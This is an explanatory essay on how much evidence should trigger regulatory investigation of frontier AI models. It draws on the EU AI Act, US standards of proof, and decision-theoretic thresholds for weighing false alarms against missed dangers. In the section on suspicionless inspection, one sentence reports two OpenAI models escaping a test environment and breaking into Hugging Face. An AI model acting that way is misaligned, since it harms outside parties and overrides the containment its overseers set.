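# What Evidence Should Trigger an Official Investigation of a Frontier AI Model

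## What an official investigation is and how law grades evidence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions in most fields of science and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and its developer may not know everything it can do even after training. Some of its abilities may be dangerous, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Governments have therefore started to give public authorities powers over these models and the companies that build them. In an official investigation, an authority that can compel answers or access gathers facts about a model or its developer. The investigation can end with the authority taking the model off the market.

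An authority must decide how much evidence of danger to require before each step of an investigation. If it requires a great deal, a dangerous model may do harm before any official has looked at it, but if it requires almost none, officials will tie up their few experts, take developers' time and make them disclose secrets over harmless models. Police and courts have long faced the same problem with human suspects, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it, such as "reasonable suspicion" and "probable cause", comes from them.

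### Which models, and which authorities

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model belongs in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review.

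Computing power is a practical test because officials can measure it and developers can estimate it before training starts, so a company knows early whether the rules will apply. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, points out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models legislators meant it to cover. The EU addresses this by letting the European Commission, its executive body, add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. Being covered by either route only allows an authority to examine a model and is not grounds for suspicion.

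The Commission has the fullest set of investigative powers, which it exercises through a department called the AI Office. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the journalist Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information to companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

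In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier models ahead of the federal government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the state's attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft bill that would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

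### The steps of an investigation

The European rules are the most detailed, so they show most clearly what an authority can do, from the mildest step to the harshest.

The mildest form of investigation is a written request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets officials ask a developer for the documentation it must already keep, and for any further information they need to check that it is following the law. The letter must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or misleading answers. Officials do not examine the model itself at this stage. Mätzler found the first of these letters, headed "Simple request for information", more complicated than its heading suggested.

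The next method is to question the people who trained and tested the model, because they know things that were never written down. In the EU, the soft version of this is a "structured dialogue", in which the AI Office asks about a company's internal testing and safeguards. It starts with an invitation and can come before the letter. An authority with stronger powers might summon named employees and make them answer under oath, which is much more intrusive.

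A compelled evaluation goes further, because officials or outside experts test the model itself. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules for such cases, allows a wide range of access. Testers might just send queries through the interface that paying customers use, or they might get the source code, the machines that host the model, and its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves). They may have all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers tried. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so an evaluation that includes them is a much bigger imposition than a letter, even if the model stays on sale.

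An interim order is a temporary restriction imposed while the facts are still uncertain. The Commission can use one to keep a model off the market in urgent cases where a breach of the law is apparent at first sight.

The Commission uses formal proceedings to decide whether to fine a company. They burden the company but also give it rights. It receives the Commission's preliminary findings, can see the documents behind them and has at least 21 days to respond in writing. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case. It can reopen the case later, for example if the company's answers were misleading or the model's risks have changed significantly.

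The most severe measures are fines and withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, officials can also ask a provider to restrict sales of a model, or to withdraw or recall the model.

These steps need not happen in this order. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, and an interim order is designed to come before them. The ranking is also rough, because a company might well prefer a two-week hold on an unreleased model to handing over the weights of a released one.

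### How the law grades evidence

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty the law requires someone to reach before acting. The examples below all come from American law, which has an unusually clear series of these standards.

At the lowest level of inquiry, officials need no suspicion. Justice John Harlan noted in *Terry v. Ohio* that a police officer may question a stranger, just as anyone else may, and that the stranger may ignore the question and walk away. The question is harmless because of that freedom. A developer that receives an information request lacks that freedom, so a routine tax audit is probably the closer comparison.

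Reasonable suspicion is a belief based on specific facts the official can state. The leading case is again *Terry v. Ohio*, from 1968. According to the National Constitution Center's summary, police in Cleveland watched three men linger near a location as if planning a burglary, stopped them, patted them down and found concealed weapons on two of them. The officers probably could not have obtained a warrant based on what they had seen, but the Supreme Court upheld the search. The justices held that an officer need not be certain that a person is armed if a reasonably prudent person in the same position would believe that somebody was in danger. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought the Court had given a police officer on the street more power than a judge has when issuing a warrant.

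Probable cause is the standard for a search warrant. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" that a search of a particular place will turn up evidence of a crime. In that case, an anonymous letter to the police of Bloomingdale, Illinois, accused a couple of living off drug sales. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back full of drugs. The police did not know who had written the letter or how the writer knew, but they confirmed the flight, a night in a motel and a car heading north, and a judge issued the warrant. The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter failed a fixed two-part test for informants. The Supreme Court dropped that test and told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, so that strong corroboration can make up for an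 unknown source. A sworn statement that an officer "has cause to suspect and does believe" something is still not enough without the facts behind it. An anonymous warning from inside an AI company would raise much the same difficulty as the Bloomingdale letter.

The remaining standards apply in trials and hearings. An ordinary lawsuit over money requires a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. A state needs clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, a rule that the encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof* traces to *Addington v. Texas* (1979). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

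### What judges think the standards mean

In 1981, for the article *Burdens of Proof* (1982), law professor McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all federal judges in the United States, including retired ones. It asked what percentage of certainty each of nine legal phrases required, including "reasonable suspicion". 195 judges completed the questionnaire, though not all answered every question, and another 60 replied with letters about the subject.

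| Standard | Everyday example | Average answer | Judges answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping and frisking someone | 29.6% | 164 |
| Probable cause | Search warrant | 44.5% | 166 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Lawsuit over money | 55.3% | 175 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Compulsory psychiatric hospitalisation | 75.0% | 170 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 171 |

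On these averages, both standards for starting an inquiry are below one half, so judges would let police stop or search people on claims that are more likely to be false than true. Requiring an AI regulator to show that a model is probably dangerous before examining it would be stricter than the standard American judges, on average, would apply to police seeking a warrant to search a home.

The judges' answers varied widely around these averages. For probable cause they ranged from 10% to 90%, with 78 judges below 50%, 52 at 50% and 36 above. One judge left reasonable suspicion blank, having "never heard of this one". Twenty-one judges put reasonable doubt at 100%, which, taken literally, would mean that no court could convict. Ten put "more probable than not" below 50%, which is hard to reconcile with what the phrase means. For "substantial evidence", a standard for reviewing other people's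 decisions, answers ranged from 10% to 100%.

There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The judges who replied were volunteers rating phrases without a case in front of them, and their answers may differ from what they do in practice. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood raised that concern about an earlier survey, suspecting that judges were giving what they took to be correct doctrine. The order of the standards seems fairly reliable, as does the finding that investigation requires much less certainty than conviction, but the exact figures are not a sound basis for a rule.

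### Why courts resist the numbers

Most courts would agree with that last point, and some go further. In *Gates*, the justices called probable cause "a fluid concept" and wrote that fixing a precise number for it "may not be helpful". They reasoned that tips and clues vary too much for one figure to cover, and that warrant applicants are often non-lawyers working in a hurry. Several of the judges who wrote to McCauliff complained that a burden of proof is a judgement of quality, or that the same phrase means different things in different cases. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* records that when one appeals court drew on a survey of judges, a dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Some courts will not define reasonable doubt even in words. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) collect such rulings, including several from a federal appeals court in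 Boston.

Another objection comes from the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who argued that telling jurors to convict at, say, 95% certainty would amount to telling them how many innocent people they may knowingly send to prison. He feared that they would then convict too easily.

The point about context also applies to an AI regulator, because a leaked memo, a failed safety test and a burst of strange behaviour in use are at least as varied as informants' tips. Tribe's objection has much less force here, since no jury is involved and nobody goes to prison because the AI Office tests a model. A specialist agency that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, with technical staff and records of how earlier cases turned out, is also better placed than a jury to work with rough probabilities. The courts' reluctance to use numbers is therefore a reason for an agency to avoid false precision,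 but not a good reason to avoid numbers altogether. One way of setting a threshold starts from such numbers, by comparing how harmful the two kinds of error would be.

### Investigating is not restricting

It makes sense to require stronger evidence for restricting a model than for investigating it, just as a police officer may stop someone on reasonable suspicion but may not jail them on it. An investigation mostly produces information. If the suspicion was wrong, the authority can drop the matter, and the developer has lost staff time and perhaps some secrecy. A restriction takes something away from everyone who was using the model or was about to, and from a developer that may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

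Requiring an authority to prove danger before it can test a model would also be circular. The best evidence about a model often comes from testing it with deep access, so the authority would need the test's results to get permission to run the test.

Investigation and restriction overlap somewhat. An interim order restricts a company before the facts are established, and an investigation can have the same effect if the company delays a release while officials ask questions. Still, an argument for investigating models on thin evidence is not by itself an argument for banning them on that evidence, so someone who opposes hasty bans can still support a low threshold for investigation.

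### A broken law and a dangerous model

Evidence that a developer broke the law is different from evidence that its model is dangerous. A company can miss a filing deadline while selling a harmless model, or comply with every rule and still train a model with a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows compelled evaluation either to check whether a provider complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk that a model may pose. The interim order, however, requires an apparent breach as well as urgency, so it might not cover a dangerous model from a law-abiding company. That gap may be small in practice, because EU law obliges the makers of the most capable models to reduce such risks, so a badly dangerous model will often involve a breach too.

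Lawyers designed most standards of proof for past events. A court asks whether a particular person did a particular thing, and that question has a true answer, even if it is hard to find. McCauliff quotes an earlier scholar on the task of a trial: "what has happened in the past must be determined". But the danger from a model may lie entirely in the future, and there may have been no wrongdoing. The danger may depend on who uses the model, which safeguards the developer adds, or what the model does in conditions that no one has tried yet.

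Some legal standards do address future harm, and they are the more useful precedents. The men in *Terry* had not yet robbed anybody, and the officer frisked them because of what they might do to him in the next minute. *Addington* is a closer precedent. A person facing compulsory hospitalisation is not accused of a crime, and the hearing depends largely on what might happen if they stay free. The Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence there because a person's liberty was at stake. A company's interest in selling a product carries some weight, but less than liberty, so it would be a mistake to apply the same standard unchanged.

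Unlike guilt in the ordinary sense, danger varies in size. The Emerging Technology Observatory's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law leaves out information that is already public in similar form. Suppose careful testing convinces every expert that a model has a one-in-fifty chance of contributing to such an incident in its first year. It would then be correct to say both that the danger is proved beyond reasonable doubt and that it is only 2% likely. A standard of proof sets how sure an official must be, but it helps only once somebody has decided how likely and how bad an outcome must be to count as dangerous.

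### False alarms and missed dangers

Whatever standard an authority adopts, it will sometimes investigate a model that turns out not to be dangerous (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to investigate a dangerous model in time (a missed danger). With the same evidence, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a lower threshold means the reverse, so only better evidence can reduce both at once.

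Courts have been fairly open about making this trade. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court explained that the two sides of a lawsuit over money share the risk of error about equally, whereas in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it, because it considers convicting an innocent person far worse than letting a guilty one go. The justices do not always agree on how much weight each error deserves. *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned how much proof a state needs before it permanently ends parents' rights to their children. The majority raised the standard to clear and convincing evidence, reasoning that parents who wrongly lose their rights lose them permanently, while a child wrongly left in foster care may still find adoptive parents after a later hearing. The dissenters accepted the method but gave the child's interests more weight.

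Applied to AI, that kind of reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion from criminal law, that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Acquitting a guilty defendant usually does limited harm, but missing a dangerous model could harm many people who had no part in the decision, and some of that harm might be irreversible. A false alarm at the information-request stage mainly burdens one company with paperwork. The burden grows as the authority moves from requesting information to demanding model weights to banning sales, so a threshold that is sensible for the first step could be reckless for the last.

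## Setting the threshold by the costs of error

An authority that wants a separate threshold for each step of an investigation can calculate each one. If officials can put rough figures on the harm from a false alarm and from a missed danger, they can work out the probability of danger at which acting and holding back are equally bad on average. They should act when the evidence puts the probability above that point.

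The American law professor John Kaplan proposed this for trials in his 1968 article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and its standard advice is to weight each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the best average. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* argue that this applies even to a trial, which is about the truth, because a juror can always be wrong, either by convicting an innocent person or by acquitting a guilty one. Anyone who thinks one of those mistakes is worse will accept more of the other to avoid it.

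### The two-error rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_MD the cost of a missed danger. If the authority acts, it makes a mistake only when the model is harmless, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. If it holds back, it makes a mistake only when the model is dangerous, which costs p × C_MD on average. Acting is better when the second figure is larger than the first. Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

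p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_MD)

Kaplan's version was P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction above by C_FA gives the same form.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91%, close to the 90.3% that American judges gave on average for proof beyond reasonable doubt. For an AI regulator, missing a dangerous model is probably worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the authority should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1%.

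The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a needless investigation and the harm of a missed one. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same, so high stakes don't justify a lower or higher threshold unless someone shows which error they make proportionally worse. *Burden of Proof*, a 2012 article by Louis Kaplow, makes this complaint about criminal law, where lawyers often cite high stakes as the reason for demanding near-certainty, even though high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse.

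Kaplan accepted that the required probability would vary with the crime, and even with the defendant. That is awkward for a court, which is supposed to treat like cases alike and can only convict or acquit. According to the MIT notes, a court cannot hold someone partly liable in proportion to the chance that they did it. An AI regulator has more options, since it can send a letter, run a test or restrict one feature of a model, and it can set a different threshold for each.

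### Paying to find out

Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, took the idea much further. He compares courts with doctors. A doctor deciding whether to give chemotherapy weighs how much it helps patients who have cancer against how much it harms those who don't. No doctor would decide by asking only whether cancer is more likely than not, or by declaring it better to leave ten sick people untreated than to treat one healthy person. Kaplow observes that licensing bodies already reason roughly as doctors do. An examiner should want a different degree of assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before licensing an ordinary motorist.

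He separates such decisions about future conduct from punishment for past acts. A fine works mainly by influencing people who are still deciding whether to break the law. The best threshold for fines therefore depends on how many of those people it would sway, and depends little on how likely it is that this particular defendant broke the law. So a probability threshold is better suited to deciding whether a model should stay on sale than to deciding whether to fine its developer for filing a report late last year.

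*Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) considers when an investigation should continue. Most cases pass through several stages, and before the last one the official usually chooses between dropping the case and spending more to gather information. The official only has to decide whether that information is worth the cost, and can leave the question of guilt until later. For decisions about future conduct, Kaplow's test is to continue when the expected gain from stopping harmful activities at a later stage exceeds the expected loss from mistakenly stopping harmless ones plus the cost of the proceedings.

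The two-error rule does not quite fit this choice, because it counts the cost of acting only when the model is harmless. An authority pays for an investigation whatever the investigation finds. Suppose that investigating costs C, that a dangerous model left alone would cause a loss of L, and that an investigation would avert a share e of that loss. Without an investigation the expected loss is p × L. With one it is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Investigating is better when p × e × L exceeds C, which gives a different threshold:

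p* = C / (eL)

C should cover the developer's costs as well as the authority's. This simple version leaves out the risk of stopping a harmless model by mistake.

The two formulas give the same threshold if the cost of a missed danger is counted net of the cost of investigating. When the model is dangerous, an investigation saves eL but still costs C, so the net loss from failing to investigate is eL − C. Using that figure in the two-error rule gives C / (eL) again.

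### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and no authority has published comparable ones. Suppose a compelled evaluation costs $20 million, counting the testers, the computing and the developer's staff time. If testers would find a real danger half the time, and the resulting fix would avert 60% of the loss, then e is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| Step | Cost (C) | Share averted (e) | Loss (L) | Threshold (p*) |
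|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled evaluation | $20 million | 0.3 | $10 billion | 0.67% |
| Compelled evaluation | $20 million | 0.3 | $1 billion | 6.7% |
| Compelled evaluation | $20 million | 0.3 | $100 million | 67% |
| Compelled evaluation | $20 million | 0.01 | $10 billion | 20% |
| Withdrawal from sale | $2 billion | 0.9 | $10 billion | 22% |
| Withdrawal from sale | $2 billion | 0.9 | $100 million | Never worthwhile |

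With $10 billion at stake, about a 1-in-150 chance of danger justifies the evaluation, but with $100 million at stake, officials would need to put the chance at about two in three. The $1 billion row is a useful middle case because California's law uses that figure for property damage in its definition of a catastrophe.

Withdrawing a model with $10 billion at stake requires a probability of disaster of about 22%, some 33 times the threshold for evaluating it. This gap is the reason to treat investigation and restriction separately. Officials who put the probability at 2% can reasonably order tests of the model while refusing to order its withdrawal.

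It is also easy to use the wrong formula. In the $100 million row, someone who applied the two-error rule with $20 million as the cost of a false alarm and $30 million (0.3 × $100 million) as the cost of a missed danger would get a threshold of 40%. They would then order evaluations that cost more than they save. With $10 billion at stake, the same mistake barely changes the threshold.

### When an investigation cannot help

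The share averted, e, matters as much as the size of the disaster but gets much less attention. It is close to zero if the authority has no power to restrict the model, if the developer has already published the weights, or if the report will arrive after the harm. When e is 0.01, the threshold for the $10 billion case rises from 0.67% to 20%. When e is 0.002, the threshold reaches 100%, and at any lower value of e the evaluation would not be justified even if officials were certain that the model was dangerous.

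Kaplow finds the same pattern in courts. If later stages are so strict that nearly every case will fail, money spent on continuing a case is largely wasted. An AI authority in that position would do better to speed up its testing or ask for stronger powers than to argue about how much suspicion it needs to investigate. However, evaluating a model that officials can no longer stop may still teach them something about the next one, and the calculation should include that benefit.

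Information is worth paying for only if it might change what somebody does. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and the illustrative figures for losses and withdrawal still apply. Without further information, each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, well below the 22% needed for withdrawal, so the authority should leave them all on sale and expect losses of $50 billion. Now suppose it tests all 100 for a total of $2 billion, and the tests flag four of the dangerous models and four harmless ones. Withdrawing those eight costs $16 billion and averts $36 billion of losses. The net gain after paying for the tests is $18 billion, even though half the withdrawals were mistakes. If the authority would have left the flagged models on sale anyway, the $2 billion would have been wasted.

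The mistaken withdrawals in this example cost $8 billion, four times as much as the tests. If officials tend to overreact to bad results, that is a reason to be more selective about which models to test. Kaplow similarly concludes that when a later stage of a court process accepts accusations too readily, it may be best to make an earlier stage stricter.

### More cases than staff

So far we have set a threshold for each model separately, as if the authority could investigate every case that met it. In practice, it will have a few dozen people who can do the work, so it will have to choose among qualifying cases.

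Suppose an office has 40 expert-weeks available. Evaluating one large model would take all 40, cost $20 million and avert $60 million of expected loss, for a net gain of $40 million. Evaluating either of two smaller models would take 20 expert-weeks, cost $5 million and avert $30 million, so evaluating both would gain $50 million. The office should evaluate the two smaller models, even though the large one offers the highest net gain of any single evaluation and easily passes its threshold.

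The formula now serves to rank cases by net gain per expert-week, and the authority works down the list until it has no staff left to assign. The cut-off therefore rises when several companies release models in the same month and falls in a quiet one. This is unsettling for developers, because the authority might leave a model alone in June that it would have examined in August. It also suggests that a legislature should write p* into law as a level of evidence that permits an investigation but does not require one. The net gain from the best case the authority had to leave out is a fair measure of what another team would be worth.

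### How developers respond

All of this takes the probability of danger as given, but companies know or can guess the threshold, and it affects what they build and how carefully they test it. Kaplow puts these effects at the centre of his analysis. Investigating more readily deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, which he calls "chilling". In his main case, where the law penalises past acts, continuing a case is worthwhile when the gain from deterrence exceeds the loss from chilling plus the cost of the proceedings.

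The size of each effect depends on how many people expect to gain about as much from an act as it would cost them. In Kaplow's illustration, a stricter policy raises the expected cost of a harmful act from 50 to 60. This newly deters only people who would gain between 50 and 60 from the act, since the old policy already deterred those who would gain less and the new one will not deter those who would gain more. Suppose a lower threshold for investigation raised the expected cost of skipping a month of safety tests from $50 million to $60 million. A company that expected to gain $200 million by being first to market would still skip the tests.

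*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes enforcement by watching for harmful acts, by checking at random, and by investigating harm that has already come to light. Under the last of these, Kaplow argues, demanding more evidence can counterintuitively increase the number of innocent people whom courts penalise. A higher threshold deters less, so more harm occurs, more inquiries follow, and each inquiry is another chance to blame the wrong person. Careful AI developers could suffer similarly if weak enforcement led to a run of accidents at other companies.

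The evidence that starts an investigation may well come from the developer's own tests. If a worrying result immediately brings in the authority, the easiest way for a developer to avoid an investigation is to test less, which leaves the authority with less evidence. A lower threshold could therefore lead the authority to miss more dangers, unless the law also requires the tests.

*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2017) describes the problem as qualitatively different from the standard value-of-information problem, and notably more complex, when these reactions are included. The formula C / (eL) is therefore only a first approximation, and it is hard to say whether it sets the threshold too high or too low for frontier AI. The cost of a $20 million evaluation seems unlikely to deter a company that has spent hundreds of millions on training, but the fear of a delayed launch might have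 a larger effect.

### Should the threshold rise with each step?

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin reached a similar view from constitutional law. In *Let's Not Bury Terry* (1998), he argues that the more a search or seizure intrudes on somebody, the stronger the official's reasons for it must be. He calls this the proportionality principle and takes it from the pat-down ruling in *Terry v. Ohio*. According to the summary of his later book in *Michigan Law Review*'s *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, courts should first assess how intrusive a technique is, then set the required certainty to match.

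Slobogin thinks the Supreme Court has applied the principle selectively since *Terry*, using it as "a smoke screen for an ad hoc agenda". *The Fourth Amendment’s Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, argues that the Court already considers intrusion without admitting it, even when deciding whether there is probable cause, which is supposedly a single standard.

Like Slobogin's principle, the cost formula sets a higher threshold for a more intrusive step, because such a step has a higher C. But in the formula a large enough L can offset any amount of intrusion, so officials who believe that a disaster would be bad enough can demand a company's weights on almost no evidence. Slobogin's principle does not allow this, because it compares the official's justification with the intrusion, and the imagined size of the harm is not a sufficient justification by itself. It also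 counts losses of privacy, property and autonomy that are difficult to express in dollars.

Slobogin reports that some critics think open-ended balancing will always favour the government, while others think the principle would regulate police conduct that needs no regulation. He takes more seriously the objection that the principle is unworkable because judges would have to rank every technique by its intrusiveness. An AI authority has an easier job than the police because it has perhaps half a dozen kinds of step to rank, and it can publish the ranking and hear complaints before using it.

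Kaplow shows that each stage of a case need not have a higher threshold than the one before, although most lawyers assume it should. By the later stages, much of the money has already been spent, so continuing costs less. A strict first stage also weeds out weak cases, so those that remain deserve less scepticism. But investigators who already know a lot have less to learn from further work, which favours a higher threshold at later stages.

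For AI, earlier spending affects the evidence threshold mainly within an investigation. Once a developer has set up secure access and trained the testers to use its systems, another week of tests might cost very little, and it would be silly to demand fresh evidence for it. The threshold for withdrawal stays high however much the authority has already spent, because almost all the losses come after the tests, when the model goes off sale and users can no longer get it.

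### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some people think that an advanced AI system could kill millions of people or worse. If such a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the threshold for a $20 million evaluation falls to a chance of about one in 150,000. Nobody could show that a new frontier model is safer than that, so the authority would investigate every one regardless of the evidence. The same calculation would justify withdrawing a $2 billion model on a chance of about one in 4,500, so anyone could get any product withdrawn by describing a terrible enough outcome.

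Part of the reply is that even a very bad disaster destroys a finite amount, and an investigation should get credit only for the loss it would avert. If a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model two months later, stopping this one averts much less than the full $10 trillion. Larger disasters are also less likely in practice, because they usually require more things to go wrong. If the chance falls tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold, the expected loss stays the same, so the most extreme scenario affects the result no more than a smaller one.

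Even if the loss is capped at $1 trillion, the threshold is still one in 15,000 for an evaluation and about one in 450 for a withdrawal. Intervening also carries a small chance of an enormous loss, because a delayed model might have helped to stop a pandemic. If officials count such remote possibilities for one option, they need to count them for both, and the decision then depends on the difference between two expected losses that nobody can estimate.

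Courts seem to require some minimum probability before they let a claim proceed. Kaplow imagines a malpractice claim in which an impeccable expert puts the chance of negligence at one in a million. A judge would surely dismiss it, even under rules that officially require no particular probability. Kaplow adds that any sensible minimum depends on the consequences. A 10% chance of falling ill justifies getting a flu shot, but hardly anyone would skip a best friend's wedding because of a 10% chance that it had been called off.

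The objection seems to me decisive against withdrawing a product on a tiny probability.

Officials cannot tell a one-in-4,500 risk from a one-in-450,000 risk, so a rule that depends on the difference gives them no guidance and a great deal of power. This objection is weaker for limited inquiries, where the supposedly absurd result is only that the authority looks briefly at every frontier model. A fixed minimum of evidence for each intrusive step, similar to Slobogin's scale, would prevent intrusive investigations based on tiny risks while still allowing a brief look at every model.

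### Guesswork

Even for ordinary risks, the inputs are guesses. Suppose officials estimate that an evaluation would cost $5 million to $50 million and avert 10% to 50% of a loss of $1 billion to $100 billion. None of those ranges is unreasonably wide, but together they allow a threshold anywhere from 0.01% to 50%.

Tribe concluded in *Trial by Mathematics* that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in the legal process, both for designing procedures and for conducting trials. Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to apply his framework is not readily available, and he does not offer it as a set of rules for judges.

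Even an authority that declines to calculate has a threshold, which implies a view about costs. Suppose it will not order a $20 million evaluation until danger is more likely than not. If the evaluation would avert 30% of the loss, the authority is acting as though the worst outcome would cost about $133 million. An official who compared that figure with California's $1 billion line might well want to change the policy. Finding such inconsistencies is probably the best use of the formula.

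An authority can also decide from ranges, without settling the exact figures. If the lowest credible estimate of the danger is above the highest credible threshold, it should investigate. If the highest estimate is below the lowest threshold, it should not. If the ranges overlap, officials can still use the calculation to find which input is causing the disagreement. In the example above it is mostly the size of the loss, which varies by a factor of 100, while the share averted varies by a factor of five. Officials who disagree about whether to test a model should therefore spend much more time on what the model could do at worst than on the price of testing.

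### When the investigation does the damage

The $20 million in the worked example is the cost if nothing goes wrong. Kaplow warns that continuing an investigation can "ruin lives and destroy entities' value even when cases are meritless". For a frontier model, the obvious risk is that the weights leak. If handing them to outside testers carries a 2% chance of a leak that would cost $5 billion, the expected cost of the evaluation rises by $100 million, which raises the threshold from 0.67% to 4%. A leak would also do the most harm when the model is dangerous, which is when the authority most wants to test it.

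Delay can cost far more than the testers' fees. If a model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a day, holding it back for 30 days adds $300 million to the cost of an investigation and raises the threshold to nearly 11%. An authority can reduce both costs, for example by testing on the developer's own machines and by starting well before the planned release. Each saving lets it investigate on weaker evidence.

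Officials might also open an investigation to punish a company that criticised the government, or to get their names in the news, and they can do a lot of damage even if they drop the case later. *Burden of Proof* treats this risk as a serious argument for a high threshold, in civil cases brought by governments as well as in prosecutions. But nobody can tell in advance which cases are abusive, so a threshold high enough to stop them would also protect companies that officials have good reason to investigate. Requiring written reasons, or a second official's approval, might deal with the problem while doing less harm.

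### Starting cheaply

The best answer to several of these objections is to start with a small step, such as an information request. Suppose a request costs $200,000 in total and by itself would avert only 2% of a $10 billion loss, because developers occasionally fix something when asked about it. The threshold is then a 0.1% probability of that loss, or 1% if the loss is only $1 billion.

A letter is valuable mainly because it helps the authority decide what to do next. Evaluating 100 models at $20 million each costs $2 billion. Writing to all 100 developers and then evaluating the 20 models with the most worrying answers costs $420 million. The answers either make a vague suspicion more specific or weaken it, so officials have better estimates when they decide whether to pay for an evaluation.

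This approach is only as reliable as the developers' replies. A developer that has not noticed a dangerous ability will send a reassuring answer in good faith, and one that has noticed may choose its words carefully. The authority would therefore also need to evaluate a few of the models whose developers sent reassuring replies, to find out how accurate those replies are. At $200,000 a letter, and with few companies building frontier models, it could write to all of them without first deciding which ones it suspects.

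## The case for investigating without suspicion

Writing to every frontier developer would be a mild form of standing oversight, in which an authority examines companies because of the business they are in, without needing grounds to suspect any of them of wrongdoing. Tax offices, food inspectors and bank supervisors already do this. The argument for treating frontier AI the same way starts with where an official's suspicion would come from.

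Most evidence that could raise suspicion would come from the developer, because the test results, the logs of strange behaviour and the employees who worry about them are all inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Whether or not OpenAI had also told officials privately, it was the source of the news. A rule that requires suspicion first therefore gives a developer considerable control over whether anyone investigates it.

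Inspecting companies that nobody suspects also shows an authority how much it is missing. Suppose there are 20 frontier models, officials suspect five, and tests show that two of the five are dangerous. The officials now know how often their suspicions are wrong, but not how many of the other 15 models are dangerous. If they test five of those at random and find one dangerous model, a reasonable guess is that about three of the 15 are dangerous. The sample is small, so a true number anywhere from one to seven would be unsurprising, but without it officials could go on believing that they had missed none.

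If inspectors visit every developer each spring, their presence doesn't suggest that any one company has done something wrong. By contrast, investigating only one company may alarm its customers and investors, and officials who know this may hesitate to begin. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for officials to target a company that has annoyed the government.

Routine inspection also weakens a developer's incentive to test less. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns of "quite perverse incentives" when rules apply only once a model shows dangerous properties. Under routine inspection, a bad result might still lead to a restriction, but a developer could no longer avoid an investigation by not running the test.

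### Demands for documents

American courts once disliked investigations without suspicion. In 1924 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wanted to go through the correspondence of tobacco companies. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to believe that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers" on the chance of finding evidence of a crime.

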